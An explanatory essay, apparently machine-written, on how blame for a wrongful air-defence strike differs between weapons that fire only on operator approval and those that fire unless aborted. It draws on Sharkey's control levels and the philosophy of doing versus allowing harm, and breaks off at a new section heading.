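# Approving a Strike or Failing to Abort It: Operator Blame in Consent-Based and Exception-Based Weapons

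## Weapons that wait for approval and weapons that fire unless stopped

Many air-defence weapons can find, track and select a target by computer, and armed forces have used such weapons for decades. In a consent-based engagement, the weapon fires at a target only after an operator approves. In an exception-based engagement, it fires at a target it has selected unless an operator aborts in time. Engineers also call these arrangements "management by consent" and "management by exception", and *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?* (Cowen and Williams, 2021), an essay for a NATO air-power centre, uses the same terms. Diplomats and campaigners more often speak of a human "in the loop" or "on the loop".

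The difference matters for blame when a strike goes wrong. If a consent-based weapon destroys an airliner, somebody approved the shot, but with an exception-based weapon, nobody may have done anything in the last seconds before launch. Philosophers and lawyers disagree about whether an operator who lets the time run out is as blameworthy as one who approves, and about how much responsibility belongs to the commander who chose the mode or the designers who built it. Those disagreements depend on details of the engagement.

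### An engagement step by step

An air-defence engagement begins with detection. A radar sends out radio waves and picks up what an object reflects.

Classification comes next. SIPRI's *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems* (2017), a survey by a Stockholm peace-research institute, found that air-defence systems generally identify threats by two simple measures, trajectory and speed. The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that defends warships at short range, is typical. Its software checks whether an object is coming closer, whether its predicted path would hit the defended point, and how fast it is moving. The gun engages only objects within a speed range that the crew can adjust.

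Other systems add information about the airspace. Crews load the flight paths of civilian and friendly military aircraft, and the system uses them to work out where it is safe to fire. Many missile-defence systems also send a coded radio challenge, known as identification friend or foe, and friendly aircraft reply to it. A correct reply confirms that an aircraft is friendly, but a missing reply doesn't show that it is hostile, because an aircraft with a faulty transponder doesn't reply either. An airliner that has strayed from its expected route can therefore be labelled hostile even when every component works as designed.

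If several threats arrive together, the software ranks them. A short-range gun generally fires at the most imminent threat first. Israel's Iron Dome estimates where each incoming rocket will land and whether it is worth intercepting.

The console then notifies the operator, showing the track, the software's label for it and the action the system is about to take. The veto window runs from this notice to the last moment at which an abort still works. In a consent-based mode, the corresponding window is the time during which an approval is still useful. The length of either window depends partly on physics. A missile that flies at 300 metres a second and first appears on radar 6 kilometres away arrives in 20 seconds, and the computer's processing takes up some of that time. According to SIPRI, the British Rapier system takes six seconds from detection to launch, so any window for its operator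 has to fit within that time.

The last step is launch, and only here do the two modes part.

| Operator's response within the window | Consent-based mode | Exception-based mode |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts the target | Weapon fires | Weapon fires |
| Rejects the target | Weapon holds fire | Weapon holds fire |
| Does not respond | Weapon holds fire | Weapon fires |

An operator who responds in time gets the same result in either mode. The modes differ only in the bottom row, which shows a lapse, when the window closes without the operator responding. The table assumes that the abort control works and that the same person would judge the same alert equally well in both modes. Experiments on automation give some reason to doubt the second assumption.

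Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of 28 air-defence systems, argue that the distinction can also break down under time pressure. In their view, once a system operates at machine speed, a required approval becomes in effect a veto with a time limit. They have a point about the quality of the decision. An operator with four seconds to approve may do little more than go along with the computer, which takes hardly more thought than failing to abort. But the bottom row of the table still holds, because a consent-based weapon does not fire if its operator freezes, however rushed the operator is.

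### Sharkey's levels of control

*Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* makes the same distinction in finer steps, with a widely used scale of five levels. The roboticist Noel Sharkey wrote it as chair of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of experts that campaigns for limits on autonomous weapons.

| Level | What the human does | Sharkey's verdict |
|---|---|---|
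| 1 | Deliberates about a target before starting any attack | Ideal |
| 2 | Chooses from a list of targets that a program supplies | Acceptable if the human really deliberates |
| 3 | Must approve a target that a program has selected | Unacceptable |
| 4 | Has "restricted time to veto" a target that a program has selected | Unacceptable |
| 5 | Takes no part in selecting the target or starting the attack | Unacceptable |

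Sharkey rejects both level 3, consent-based engagement, and level 4, exception-based engagement, on grounds that only partly overlap. The objection to level 3 is automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a computer's suggestion and stop looking for evidence against it. At level 4, the short time to intervene makes that bias worse. Sharkey also objects that a level 4 attack goes ahead unless a human intervenes, which in Sharkey's view undermines the presumptions in the law of war that protect civilians. This second objection concerns only what happens when no one intervenes, so it would stand even if operators judged equally well in both modes.

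The idea of grading control this way comes from research on remotely supervised machines. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied remotely operated underwater vehicles and drew up a ten-step scale of automation. At one end the human does the whole job, and at the other the computer does it and decides whether to report anything. At the fifth step the computer acts if the human approves, and at the sixth it acts after giving the human time to stop it. Sharkey (2016), in *Staying in the loop*, applied this approach to weapons, partly to make clearer who is responsible for what. A court or commander cannot tell from the label "autonomous" or "semi-autonomous" alone what the operator could have done.

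The terms "in the loop" and "on the loop" have a similar weakness. SIPRI describes an operator who must approve each launch as "in the loop" and one who can only abort as "on the loop". Bode and Watts put Sharkey's level 3 "on the loop" because the operator reacts to a target the machine has already picked, but their own outline of a launch puts required approval "in the loop". So two people who agree that a weapon had a human on the loop may disagree about whether it fired when that human did nothing.

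### Systems with an automatic or supervised mode

SIPRI counted at least 89 countries with automatic air-defence systems in 2017. Most are meant to stop threats that arrive too fast, or in numbers too large, for a crew to handle one by one.

Phalanx is the usual example. It defends a ship against missiles and aircraft that have got past the ship's other weapons, and it can also engage small boats. Armies have used a land version to protect bases from rockets, artillery shells and mortar rounds.

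Published accounts differ on how Phalanx and similar guns normally run. SIPRI assumes that they run in an exception-based mode as standard, because they have so little time, but concedes that information on their rules of engagement is scarce. Horowitz (2016), in *The Ethics & Morality of Robotic Warfare*, writes instead that an operator normally identifies the target and fires, and switches on the automatic mode only when there are too many threats to handle, with an override switch to stop it. The British government stated in a 2014 parliamentary answer, which Bode and Watts quote, that a human must authorise weapons release even with Phalanx. These accounts may all be true of different navies. "Authorise" in the British answer may also mean a single decision to turn on the automatic mode, after which the gun could engage each missile unless stopped. The wording leaves this unclear, which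 matters a good deal for blame because switching on a mode is a different decision from approving a target.

Aegis, the combat system on many US Navy warships, links radar, computers and several kinds of missile for both attack and defence. SIPRI reports that crews reserve its fully automatic mode for self-defence against anti-ship cruise missiles. A human decides whether to fire at other targets. On 3 July 1988 the USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people aboard. By the accounts SIPRI relies on, Aegis had correctly shown that the aircraft was climbing and sending signals on a civilian frequency. The officers, under stress and expecting an attack, mistook it for a descending combat aircraft and decided to fire. Requiring human approval therefore does not guarantee that such mistakes won't happen, even when the system's information is correct.

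Patriot is a US ground-based missile system used against aircraft and ballistic missiles. John Hawley, a psychologist who first worked with Patriot in the late 1970s, describes two operating modes in a 2017 report for the think tank CNAS. In semi-automatic mode, the computer supports the engagement but the operator remains in the loop. In Hawley's account, automatic mode was a significant jump beyond earlier air-defence systems. Crews can also set aircraft identification to manual or automatic, separately from the firing mode. SIPRI expects the choice of mode to depend on the kind of threat, how close it is and the circumstances of the operation. Patriot matters to arguments about operator blame because its batteries shot down two allied aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

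Active protection systems are at the fast end of the range. They sit on tanks and other armoured vehicles and destroy or deflect incoming anti-tank missiles and rockets. Israel's Trophy is the best known. According to one report that SIPRI cites, a system with a reaction time of 300 milliseconds can stop a typical anti-tank missile only if it comes from at least 400 metres away, while one that reacts in half a millisecond can stop a missile launched from within 10 metres. The US advocacy group ARI says physics determines how much time these systems have to respond. A person needs about a fifth of a second just to react to a light. All 17 models in SIPRI's data therefore carry out the whole sequence, from detection to firing, without a human.

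*Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper first published by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) in October 2025, lists active protection systems among defensive weapons whose users can cancel or suspend an attack. SIPRI's account is more exact. The crew can override the system or shut it down, but no one can veto a particular interception, because it is over in milliseconds. For any single shot, such a system is therefore at Sharkey's level 5, even though the crew can shut it down. When the window for stopping an attack is too short for an operator to act, the operator cannot be said to have failed to abort it.

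According to the ICRC, weapons that select their own targets typically attack missiles and other projectiles, radars and warships. Armed forces mostly use them where civilians are absent, and a human operator supervises almost all of them in real time. These limits are fairly reassuring, but the ICRC sees them loosening as militaries invest in weapons for attack, including loitering munitions, which circle an area until they find something to strike. Long-range air defence already operates where civilians may be present, since airliners use the same sky.

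### What a lapse costs in each mode

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows why a commander might choose either mode. Suppose that a battery's system raises 1,000 alerts, of which 980 are real threats and 20 are false, meaning that the system has labelled something harmless as hostile. The operator judges 80% of each kind correctly and runs out of time on the other 20%. To separate lapses from decisions, suppose that the console has one key for accepting a target and one for rejecting it, and that the operator presses one of them whenever they reach a judgement in time.

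| | 980 real threats | 20 false targets |
|---|---|---|
| Operator decides in time (either mode) | 784 engaged | 16 spared |
| Operator lapses, consent-based mode | 196 not engaged | 4 spared |
| Operator lapses, exception-based mode | 196 engaged | 4 struck |

The operator is equally skilled in both modes and lapses 200 times in each. In the consent-based mode, those lapses leave 196 real threats unengaged and spare 4 false targets. In the exception-based mode, the battery fires on all 200 of those targets. Over the whole period, the consent-based battery engages 784 threats and hits nothing harmless, while the exception-based battery engages all 980 threats and makes 4 wrongful strikes.

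Which result is better depends on how bad each kind of error is. Let M stand for the harm of leaving one real threat unengaged and W for the harm of one wrongful strike. The consent-based lapses cost 196 × M and the exception-based lapses cost 4 × W. The exception-based mode does less harm overall as long as W is less than 49 times M. More generally, if f is the share of alerts that are false and lapses are equally common among real and false alerts, the exception-based mode comes out ahead when

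W / M < (1 − f) / f

How often the operator lapses does not affect the comparison between the two modes. A slower operator makes both worse in the same proportion, so the break-even point does not change.

The break-even ratio depends heavily on the share of false alerts. If half the alerts were false, as might happen in a quiet period with heavy civilian traffic, the ratio would fall from 49 to 1, and an exception-based mode would be very hard to defend. A ship under missile attack in open water is close to the other extreme, because almost everything approaching at missile speed is a missile, and one that gets through can kill much of the crew.

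The assumption that lapses are equally common among real and false alerts favours the exception-based mode. An ambiguous track takes longer to check than an obvious missile. If the operator ran out of time on half of the false alerts instead of a fifth, the exception-based battery would strike 10 harmless targets while still engaging the extra 196 threats, and the break-even ratio would drop to 19.6. The example simplifies in other ways too. A threat that one battery leaves unengaged may miss, or another layer of defence may stop it, which lowers M. The example also assumes that the operator sometimes runs out of time but never misjudges an alert. Mistakes like the one aboard the *Vincennes* would add the same number of wrongful strikes to both modes.

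The acceptance key also records a decision that an exception-based weapon may leave unrecorded. SIPRI describes the operator's role in that mode as supervising and, if necessary, aborting. If the console has only an abort control, an operator who is satisfied with a target waits. In the example, 984 of the 1,000 windows would then close without any input: 784 because the operator had judged the threat to be real, and 200 because time ran out. An investigator with only the console's log could not tell whether the operator had decided to let the weapon fire or had failed to reach any decision, a difference that matters for blame. In a consent-based mode, every launch follows an approval, even if the approval was careless.

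### Doing, allowing and four operators

Moral philosophers distinguish between doing harm and allowing it. A person does harm by bringing it about, and allows harm, by omission, if they could have prevented it but didn't. Someone who holds a swimmer's head under water does harm, while someone who stands on the bank with a rope and watches the swimmer drown allows it. When a person allows harm, it comes from a process already under way, such as a current, an illness or another person's action. Approving a strike seems at first to be doing harm, and letting a veto window close seems to be allowing it, because the weapon's launch sequence is already under way, like the current.

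Four imaginary operators make the comparison more precise. Each is on duty at an air-defence battery whose system has wrongly marked an airliner as hostile, and in each case the battery shoots it down.

Operator A works in a consent-based mode. A knows that the aircraft is an airliner, has a motive for wanting it shot down, and approves the strike.

Operator B works in an exception-based mode. B knows what A knows and has the same motive. B can reach the abort control and has plenty of time to use it, but lets the time run out without aborting the strike.

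Operator C also works in an exception-based mode. C has seen the alert but is still checking what the aircraft is when the abort window closes.

Operator D, in the same mode, never noticed the alert.

A and B have the same knowledge and motive, and the same people die. They differ only in that A pressed a key and B did not, so any difference in blame has to come from that fact or from something that follows from it. An observer watching their hands would see no difference between B, C and D, and the console's log would be the same for all three. They differ in what went on in their minds. The description leaves open some facts that could matter a great deal, including whether C was slow or the window was too short for any competent check, and whether D was asleep or dealing with thirty other alerts.

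Changing the weapon's mode would not affect the four operators equally. If C and D had been just as slow and inattentive in a consent-based mode, the airliner would have flown on. B could have brought it down in that mode only by approving the strike, as A did.

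## The view that failing to abort is less wrong than approving

Most people think that killing someone is harder to justify than letting someone die. If that judgement applies to weapons, A killed the airliner's passengers by approving the strike, while B, who knew and wanted the same things, only allowed an exception-based weapon to kill them by letting the veto window close. B would then have done something less wrong than A. C, who was still checking, and D, who never noticed the alert, could use the same defence and add that they meant no harm. Philosophers have defended the distinction in different ways, and their arguments help some of these operators much more than others.

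### Who started the fatal sequence

In *Killing and Letting Die*, the philosopher Philippa Foot asks who started the sequence of events that led to a death. A person who puts poison in someone's drink starts a fatal sequence and is, in Foot's special sense, "the agent" of the death. So is a person who keeps such a sequence going. Someone who fails to interrupt a sequence that began without them only allows the death.

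Foot compares two rescues. In the first, rescuers are driving to save five people from the incoming tide when they hear of a man in danger somewhere else. They do not have time to save him too, so they drive on and he dies. In the second, the man is stuck on the narrow road ahead, and the rescuers can reach the five only by driving over him. Both times the choice is between one death and five, but Foot thinks the rescuers may leave the man to die in the first case and may not run him over in the second.

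Two kinds of rights explain the difference. People have a right not to be interfered with, which gives everyone else a negative duty not to interfere, and they sometimes have a right to help, which gives others a positive duty to provide it. Either right can give way in special circumstances, but interfering with someone usually requires more justification than withholding help. The five people's need outweighs the man's claim to be rescued but not his right not to be run over.

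The same contrast can arise at an air-defence console. Suppose an exception-based battery has begun to engage two harmless aircraft, a small plane with five people aboard and a glider with one, and the operator has time to abort only one launch. The operator saves the plane and lets the glider be destroyed. Now suppose the battery is in consent-based mode and a hostile missile is chasing the plane. The only shot that would stop the missile would also destroy the glider. On Foot's view, the operator may not approve that shot, even though the glider pilot's death would be only a side effect.

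Foot's distinction separates A's case from B's. Foot notes that the man on the road in the second rescue is in danger only from the rescuers. The airliner above A's battery is in much the same position, because a false label does it no harm until somebody approves a strike. But the airliner above B's battery is in danger before B does anything.

Foot does not draw the line between acts and omissions. Turning off a respirator is an act, but it seems to Foot morally the same as allowing the patient to die. Foot adds that the moral problems would not change if somebody had to turn the respirator on each morning. Either kind of respirator holds off an illness that would kill the patient, whereas a weapon does the killing itself, and its default determines whether a fatal sequence begins if the operator does nothing. Foot's example therefore need not count against B, even though consent-based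 and exception-based weapons also differ in what happens when nobody touches the controls.

Another of Foot's examples is more awkward for B. An actor who fails to turn up spoils the performance rather than merely allowing it to be spoiled. Woollard, in *Doing and Allowing, Threats and Sequences* (2008), suggests that the actor starts a very short sequence by staying away. If a battery relies on its operator's check as a theatre relies on its cast, B's silence might also start a sequence, but that depends on the operator's duties. It also matters whether B switched on the automatic mode, since a person who creates a danger may have stronger duties than a bystander.

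Even if B only allowed the deaths, Foot's account does little to excuse B. James Rachels described a man who finds a child drowning in a bath and leaves it there. Foot accepts that this is ordinarily as bad as pushing the child under, because charity and the special duty of care that people owe to children both require a rescue. Leaving the child and drowning it break different duties, but the difference changes the verdict only when something overrides the duty to help without overriding the duty not to harm. Nothing overrides B's duty to help, because B could have aborted easily and had no better use for the time. B also wanted the passengers dead, and Foot holds that nobody can justify deliberately aiming at an evil by pointing out that they did not start it.

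The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* reports a similar limit in Warren Quinn's defence of the distinction. Quinn thought the distinction was more about justification than about other kinds of moral evaluation. If failing to abort is easier to justify than approving, that does little to help an operator who has no justification to offer.

C may well have a justification for not aborting. C does not know whether the aircraft is harmless, and aborting would let a real attacker through. The attacker would have started that attack, so C would be allowing harm by aborting as well as by waiting. An operator who approves a strike in a consent-based mode has a heavier burden of justification.

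A rough calculation shows the difference this could make. Let p be the chance, on the operator's evidence, that the target is a real threat. M and W are again the harms of a missed threat and a wrongful strike. If doing and allowing weigh the same, the strike should go ahead in either mode when

pM > (1 − p)W

Someone who agrees with Foot would want more before approving. A crude way to express this is to multiply the harm of a wrongful approval by a number k greater than 1, so that approving requires

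pM > k(1 − p)W

while letting a launch continue still requires only the first condition. If M and W are equal and k is 3, an operator should approve only when more than 75% sure that the target is hostile, but may let a launch continue when more than 50% sure. At 60%, the same person with the same evidence should withhold approval in one mode and need not abort in the other. Foot speaks of rights and gives no such multiplier, and the numbers are invented. But the calculation fits Foot's claim that interfering takes more justification than withholding help.

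On this account, C is therefore fully excused if the evidence made a real threat likely enough, but has no excuse if the screen plainly showed an airliner and C dithered. D resembles the rescuers in the first jeep if D was aborting other mistaken launches instead, but not if D was asleep, because there was then no competing rescue.

### What the passengers and the operator can each demand

Foot's appeal to rights raises the question of why rights against interference should be stronger than rights to help. In the 2015 book *Doing and Allowing Harm*, Fiona Woollard argues that nothing could really belong to a person, not even their own body, unless morality protected them from harmful imposition. My body would not really be mine if others were permitted to destroy it whenever doing so produced a slightly better result.

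This protection forbids other people from imposing on a person's body, through constraints on doing harm, and limits how much morality can require of that person's body, time and money, through limits on duties to help. In the 3:16 AM interview *On Doing and Allowing Harm*, Woollard gives the example of running a marathon to raise money for a life-saving charity. There is a moral reason to run it, but nobody is entitled to blame someone who doesn't, or to demand an explanation from them.

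A strike on an airliner is about as severe an imposition as there could be, so A's approval was wrong under the first part of the defence. The second part does very little to help B, because B only had to press one key to abort.

Woollard's account of the duty to help makes B's position worse. According to a review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, a person's authority over their own body need not be absolute, and it leaves room for some obligation to help others. Roger Crisp's abstract for the Stockholm Philosophy Colloquium describes Woollard's view that people must make substantial sacrifices if they are personally involved in an emergency. Being physically close to the victims, being the only person who can help them, or having a personal encounter with them is normally enough to make someone personally involved. B may sit many kilometres from the airliner and never speak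 to anyone aboard, but if B's console has the only working abort control, B is the only person who can help. B ought then to make a substantial sacrifice if necessary, but refused even a trivial one. Even if two colleagues could also have aborted, it is hard to see what B would have been protecting by leaving the task to them.

Woollard gives a good reason to think that A and B commit different wrongs, but B's wrong may still be serious. Duties to help have limits in order to protect people from burdensome demands, and B faced no such demand.

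If the aircraft had been hostile, aborting could have got C and the rest of the crew killed. A limit on how much a person must sacrifice might then excuse C for not aborting on a slim suspicion of error, but not for ignoring strong evidence that the target was an airliner. Watching a screen for hours without a break is a real burden, and a passer-by would have no duty to take it on. But D accepted the job, which changes what others can fairly expect of D.

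### Counting the ways an operator could have moved

Foot and Woollard both rely on judgements about who has interfered with whom. Jonathan Bennett wanted to draw the line without using moral judgements, and then see whether the line mattered morally. He worked on the problem for three decades, from an article in 1966 to *The Act Itself* in 1995. His *Morality and Consequences* (1980) gives the test in detail.

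Bennett compares two cases involving a vehicle on a slope that ends at a cliff. In the first, a person pushes the vehicle and it rolls over the edge. In the second, the vehicle is already rolling, and the person could stop it by shoving a rock into its path but doesn't. For each case, Bennett considers every way the person could have moved at the crucial moment, including keeping still. Some of those movements would have led to the vehicle's destruction, and the rest would have left it intact.

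In the first story, only a shove would send the vehicle over the cliff, so very few of the person's possible movements would lead to the crash. In the second, nearly all of them would, including smiling, sitting down or making a daisy chain. On Bennett's test, a person allowed a harm if most of the movements available to them would have led to it, and made it happen if hardly any would have.

Because there are infinitely many ways to move, Bennett compares their shares of the total rather than counting them. Two movements have equal shares if their descriptions are equally specific, for instance if each fixes a speed and direction within the same margin. Every movement that puts the rock in the vehicle's path then has an "echo", a near miss in which the foot swings slightly to one side. The echoes alone have as large a share as those movements, and a vast number of other movements look nothing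 like an attempt to move a rock.

To apply the test to a console, suppose that A's possible movements at the moment of approval fall into 10,000 equally specific kinds, 20 of which press the approval key. The airliner is lost after those 20 and survives after the other 9,980. For B, at the last moment when an abort still works, 20 kinds of movement press the abort key, and the weapon fires after the other 9,980. By this test, A kills the people on the airliner and B allows them to die. C and D get the same result as B, because the test doesn't depend on what anyone knew or wanted.

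The test gives an odd result for an exception-based console that also has a key for accepting targets. An operator who presses that key still counts as only allowing the strike, since the weapon would have fired after almost any other movement too. The philosopher Andrew Sepielli, in *How to Challenge Common-Sense Morality*, states the test more exactly, asking how many movements would have led to the victim being harmed "when and how he was". If pressing the key makes the weapon fire sooner, few movements would have led to that exact strike, so the operator counts as killing. A few seconds' difference in launch time seems a weak reason to say that the operator killed someone rather than allowed a death.

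The best-known objection to Bennett's test concerns keeping still. Bennett describes Henry, who sits in a sealed room full of fine metallic dust. If he stays motionless for two minutes, the dust will settle and close an electric circuit, but any movement will stir the air and prevent this. Only one of Henry's options closes the circuit, so by Bennett's test he makes it close by sitting still, though most people would say that he lets it close. A weapon could work the same way if a sensor in the operator's seat treated any movement as an abort, so that the weapon fired only if the operator froze. By Bennett's test, an operator who froze in that seat would kill, while B, who freezes at an ordinary console, merely allows the deaths.

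In *Negation and Abstention*, Bennett accepts this result. In almost every real situation, keeping still has the same effect as most other behaviour, and Bennett suspects that people carry this association over to the rare cases where it doesn't hold. If Henry strains to stay motionless because he wants the circuit to close, he seems much more like someone making it happen. This reply works for a determined Henry but is less convincing for one dozing in a chair. Sepielli proposes asking what the same behaviour would lead to in normal circumstances, so that keeping still would count as allowing even in the strange seat. This change makes no difference to A or B, whose consoles are ordinary.

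Bennett also discusses a rival test, drawn from Alan Donagan's work, which depends on whether the harm would have happened if the person had exercised no agency, as if asleep or on autopilot. The airliner would have survived if A had been asleep, but it would have been shot down if B had been. Both tests therefore distinguish A from B in the same way, which makes it hard to deny that there is some real difference between approving and failing to abort.

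Bennett concludes that the difference carries no moral weight in itself. Someone who is to blame for conduct with a disastrous result is no less to blame merely because most of the other things they could have done would have had the same result. B's 9,980 fatal alternatives did not make the result any better for the people aboard the airliner, and B knew which 20 would have saved them. Bennett's view corresponds to k = 1 in the earlier calculation.

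Bennett thinks a confusion underlies the better defence that Donagan's test may seem to offer B, which is that the weapon would have fired even if nobody had been at the console. A person whose agency played no part in a harm did not act wrongly, but someone who knew they could have prevented it cannot say they had nothing to do with it just because it would also have happened without them. The confusion is tempting with an exception-based weapon because the weapon really would have fired with nobody at the console.

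Defenders of the distinction who are confident that doing harm is worse than allowing it can conclude that Bennett has left something out. On Sepielli's account, Bennett argues that doing is no worse than allowing because they differ only in whether few or most of the agent's possible movements would have led to the harm, and the number of such movements doesn't matter morally. Foot's rescues give the defenders some support, because both leave one man dead and five people alive, yet they seem very different.

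Bennett would answer that such pairs may differ in some other way, as in an example he borrows from Judith Jarvis Thomson. Many people refuse to let a surgeon kill one patient for organs that would save five, yet would divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one. In both cases the choice is between killing one person and letting five die, so something else must explain why people judge them differently. Foot explains it by saying that switching a trolley only diverts a fatal sequence that is already under way. Neither side has a decisive case. Bennett concedes that the measure deals with hand gestures and foot shoves, when what matters in moral life is more often betrayal or sharing, so it may well miss something. But what it misses would have to favour B in particular, and Foot's own treatment of the drowning child suggests that it wouldn't.

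Bennett does find one morally important difference that tends to go along with the distinction, which is difficulty. An order not to do something is usually easier to obey than an order to do it, because there are so many ways of not doing it. Bennett compares being banished from Liechtenstein with being banished to it. A could have avoided killing anyone by doing almost anything, including falling asleep. An operator in an exception-based mode has to work out that a particular movement is needed and then make it, all within a few seconds. That difficulty partly excuses C and, if the console was busy, D. B doesn't have this excuse, because B had time to spare and already knew what the aircraft was.

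### When an abort would not have worked

Another argument does separate A from B sharply, but only in special circumstances. It begins with a case by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, which Fischer (1997) calls "Shark" in *Responsibility, Control, and Omissions* and later writers call "Sharks". John is walking along a beach and sees a child struggling in the water. He believes he could save the child with little effort, but he can't be bothered and walks on. The child drowns. Unknown to John, sharks between the beach and the child would have eaten him if he had jumped in.

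John behaves badly, and Fischer thinks John may be responsible for deciding not to help and for not trying. But he isn't responsible for failing to save the child, because he could not have done so.

Acts seem to work differently. In a companion case, Matthew sees a drowning child, jumps in and saves the child. If he had considered walking on, irresistible guilt would have driven him into the water anyway, so he could not have done otherwise. He still deserves praise for the rescue. Fischer and Ravizza therefore first proposed that a person can be responsible for an act without having been able to do anything else, but can be responsible for an omission only if they were able to do what they omitted. *The Requirement of Alternative Possibilities for Moral Responsibility* (Whiteley, 1992) examines this asymmetry at length.

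A plausible reason for the difference is that Matthew's own decision and movements brought the child ashore, and the guilt in reserve played no part. John's movements did not cause the drowning. He is connected to it only by the thought that he could have prevented it, and in this case he couldn't have.

In a variation of these cases, neither A nor B could have saved the airliner. A second officer will approve the strike if A does not. B's abort control has a broken wire, and B doesn't know it. A approves and B lets the window close, both for the same bad motive. A is responsible for the deaths, since A's approval launched the missile and the second officer did nothing. B is responsible for deciding not to abort and for not trying, but not for failing to prevent the deaths. This difference supports the view that failing to abort is less wrong than approving, at least in terms of responsibility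 for the result, though B's character looks no better than A's.

Fischer and Ravizza later gave up the asymmetry. Harry Frankfurt had pointed out that John might be unable to save the child for a different reason. Suppose there are no sharks, but if John had started to consider a rescue, an irresistible desire to do something else would have stopped him. He never considers it. John could not have saved the child, yet he seems fully responsible for not doing so, because the obstacle, like Matthew's guilt, played no part in what happened.

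Their revised theory requires what Fischer calls guidance control, for both acts and omissions. For an omission like John's, this has two parts. The failure to move must come from the person's own way of deciding, which must be able to respond to reasons. The outcome must also depend on the movement, meaning that the harm would not have followed if the person had moved differently under the actual conditions. The second part is missing when there are sharks in the water, because John could not have saved the child by swimming. Both parts are present in the case of Frankfurt's irresistible desire, because the desire never came into play and a swim would have saved the child.

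Swenson disputes this solution in *The Frankfurt Cases and Responsibility for Omissions*, using a series of cases that starts with sharks in the water, moves to sharks in a pen, and ends with no sharks threatening John. If John is not responsible in the first case, Swenson argues, there is no principled point in the series at which to start holding him responsible, and this casts doubt on the judgement that people like Matthew are responsible when they could not have done otherwise. If Swenson is right, the second officer's readiness to approve might excuse A as well. Cova (2017) replies that Swenson overlooks two basic conditions of responsibility, which concern what the agent did and what explains it, and cites experiments in which most people hold an agent like Matthew responsible.

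The dispute hardly matters when the veto window is too short to use. If the window lasts a tenth of a second, which is shorter than human reaction time, no movement that an operator begins after the notice can stop the launch. Such a window is like sharks that are already in the water, because it is part of the actual conditions and would defeat any attempt. On both the original theory and the revised one, B, C and D are not at all responsible for failing to stop the strike, whatever their motives. B could still deserve blame for having planned beforehand to let such a launch go ahead.

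Most windows that trouble operators are longer than that, and the argument then gives them less of an excuse. Suppose that C has four seconds and that a competent check takes ten. C could have saved the airliner by pressing the abort key, so the outcome did depend on C's movements, but C could not have found out in time that the key needed pressing. Fischer's conditions concern control, while C's better excuse is unavoidable ignorance. That ignorance excuses C for not recognising the airliner, but not necessarily for failing to abort while still unsure. Whether C should have aborted depends on how likely a real attack was and how much harm each mistake would do. An operator who aborted every launch they could not check would turn the weapon into something close to a consent-based one. If a competent check takes only three seconds and C was simply slow, the length of the window is no excuse.

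D is comparable to Sam in an example of Randolph Clarke's that Fischer discusses. Sam promises to babysit and forgets. He is responsible for not turning up because he is responsible for forgetting, and he would have turned up if he had remembered. D likewise could have aborted the strike if D had noticed the alert, so any excuse must depend on why D didn't notice it. If thirty alerts appeared at once, each with a four-second window, D had about 0.13 seconds for each, less than a person needs to react to a light, and could not have checked them all however diligent D was. If there was only one alert and D had dozed off after choosing to stay up all night, D could have prevented the strike by arriving rested.

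## The view that failing to abort is as wrong as approving

B knowingly let an exception-based weapon shoot down an airliner, wanted the airliner destroyed, and could have saved it by pressing one key. Many people would see no reason to blame B less than A, who approved a strike with the same knowledge and motive. Philosophers have reached that conclusion in two different ways. James Rachels denied that the difference between killing and letting die matters in itself. Warren Quinn thought it did matter, but defined doing harm so that it includes some cases where a person does nothing while a machine kills. Their arguments have different consequences for operators with better motives than B's.

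### Smith, Jones and the two operators

Rachels (1975) wrote *Active and Passive Euthanasia* for doctors. In December 1973, the American Medical Association had condemned mercy killing but allowed doctors to stop extraordinary treatment of a dying patient. To find out whether killing is in itself worse than letting someone die, Rachels looked for two cases that differ only in that respect.

Smith will gain a large inheritance if his six-year-old cousin dies, so he sneaks into the bathroom and drowns the child in the bath. Jones would gain in the same way and goes in with the same plan. As he enters, the child slips, hits his head and falls face down in the water. Jones stands by, ready to push the child's head back under if he has to, but the child drowns without Jones touching him.

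Rachels thinks that neither man behaved better, since both wanted the money and wanted the child dead. If letting die were less bad in itself, Jones could partly defend himself by saying that he only stood and watched, but Rachels calls this plea "no defense at all".

A corresponds to Smith and B to Jones. The match is exact only if B, like Jones, would have killed had it been necessary. If B would have been unwilling to press an approval key, B was less determined than A, and we might blame B slightly less for that reason. But that reason would not apply if B had been fully prepared to approve.

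Rachels argues that letting someone die is something a person does by not doing other things, much as one can insult a man by not shaking his hand. A doctor who deliberately lets a patient die of an easily curable illness has made a decision that others can judge as they would a decision to kill. B's decision to leave the abort key alone can be judged in the same way, even if B insists on having done nothing.

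Rachels also explains why killing seems worse than letting someone die. The killings people hear about are mostly murders, while the cases they hear about of letting someone die mostly involve doctors acting out of kindness. People then conclude that killing is worse in itself, when the difference comes from the motives. They may make a similar mistake about weapons. When someone mentions a missed abort, people probably picture a hurried or confused operator like C, and few picture B.

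The argument is meant to hold for good motives too. In Rachels's view, a doctor who lets a patient die for humane reasons is in the same moral position as one who gives a lethal injection for humane reasons, and if the decision was a mistake, it is equally regrettable whichever method was used. On this view, an operator who honestly concludes that an aircraft is hostile and lets the weapon fire is in the same moral position as one who reaches that conclusion and approves the strike. In the earlier calculation, this means setting k, the extra weight on harm that an operator approves, at 1.

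C and D made no such decision. Under Rachels's argument, they could not excuse themselves by saying they only allowed the deaths, but they could still plead ignorance or overload. So could a consent-based operator who approved in error.

Someone who wants only to blame A and B equally would take on much more by accepting Rachels's general conclusion. In the earlier example, a consent-based battery can save a plane with five people aboard only by firing a missile that will also destroy a glider. If killing is no worse than letting die, the operator should normally approve the shot and kill the glider pilot. Woollard (2024) describes the same problem on a larger scale in *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I*. Without the distinction, either people may kill to protect their own projects, or they must make constant sacrifices to save strangers. Some philosophers accept that people must make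 these sacrifices.

### What one matched pair can prove

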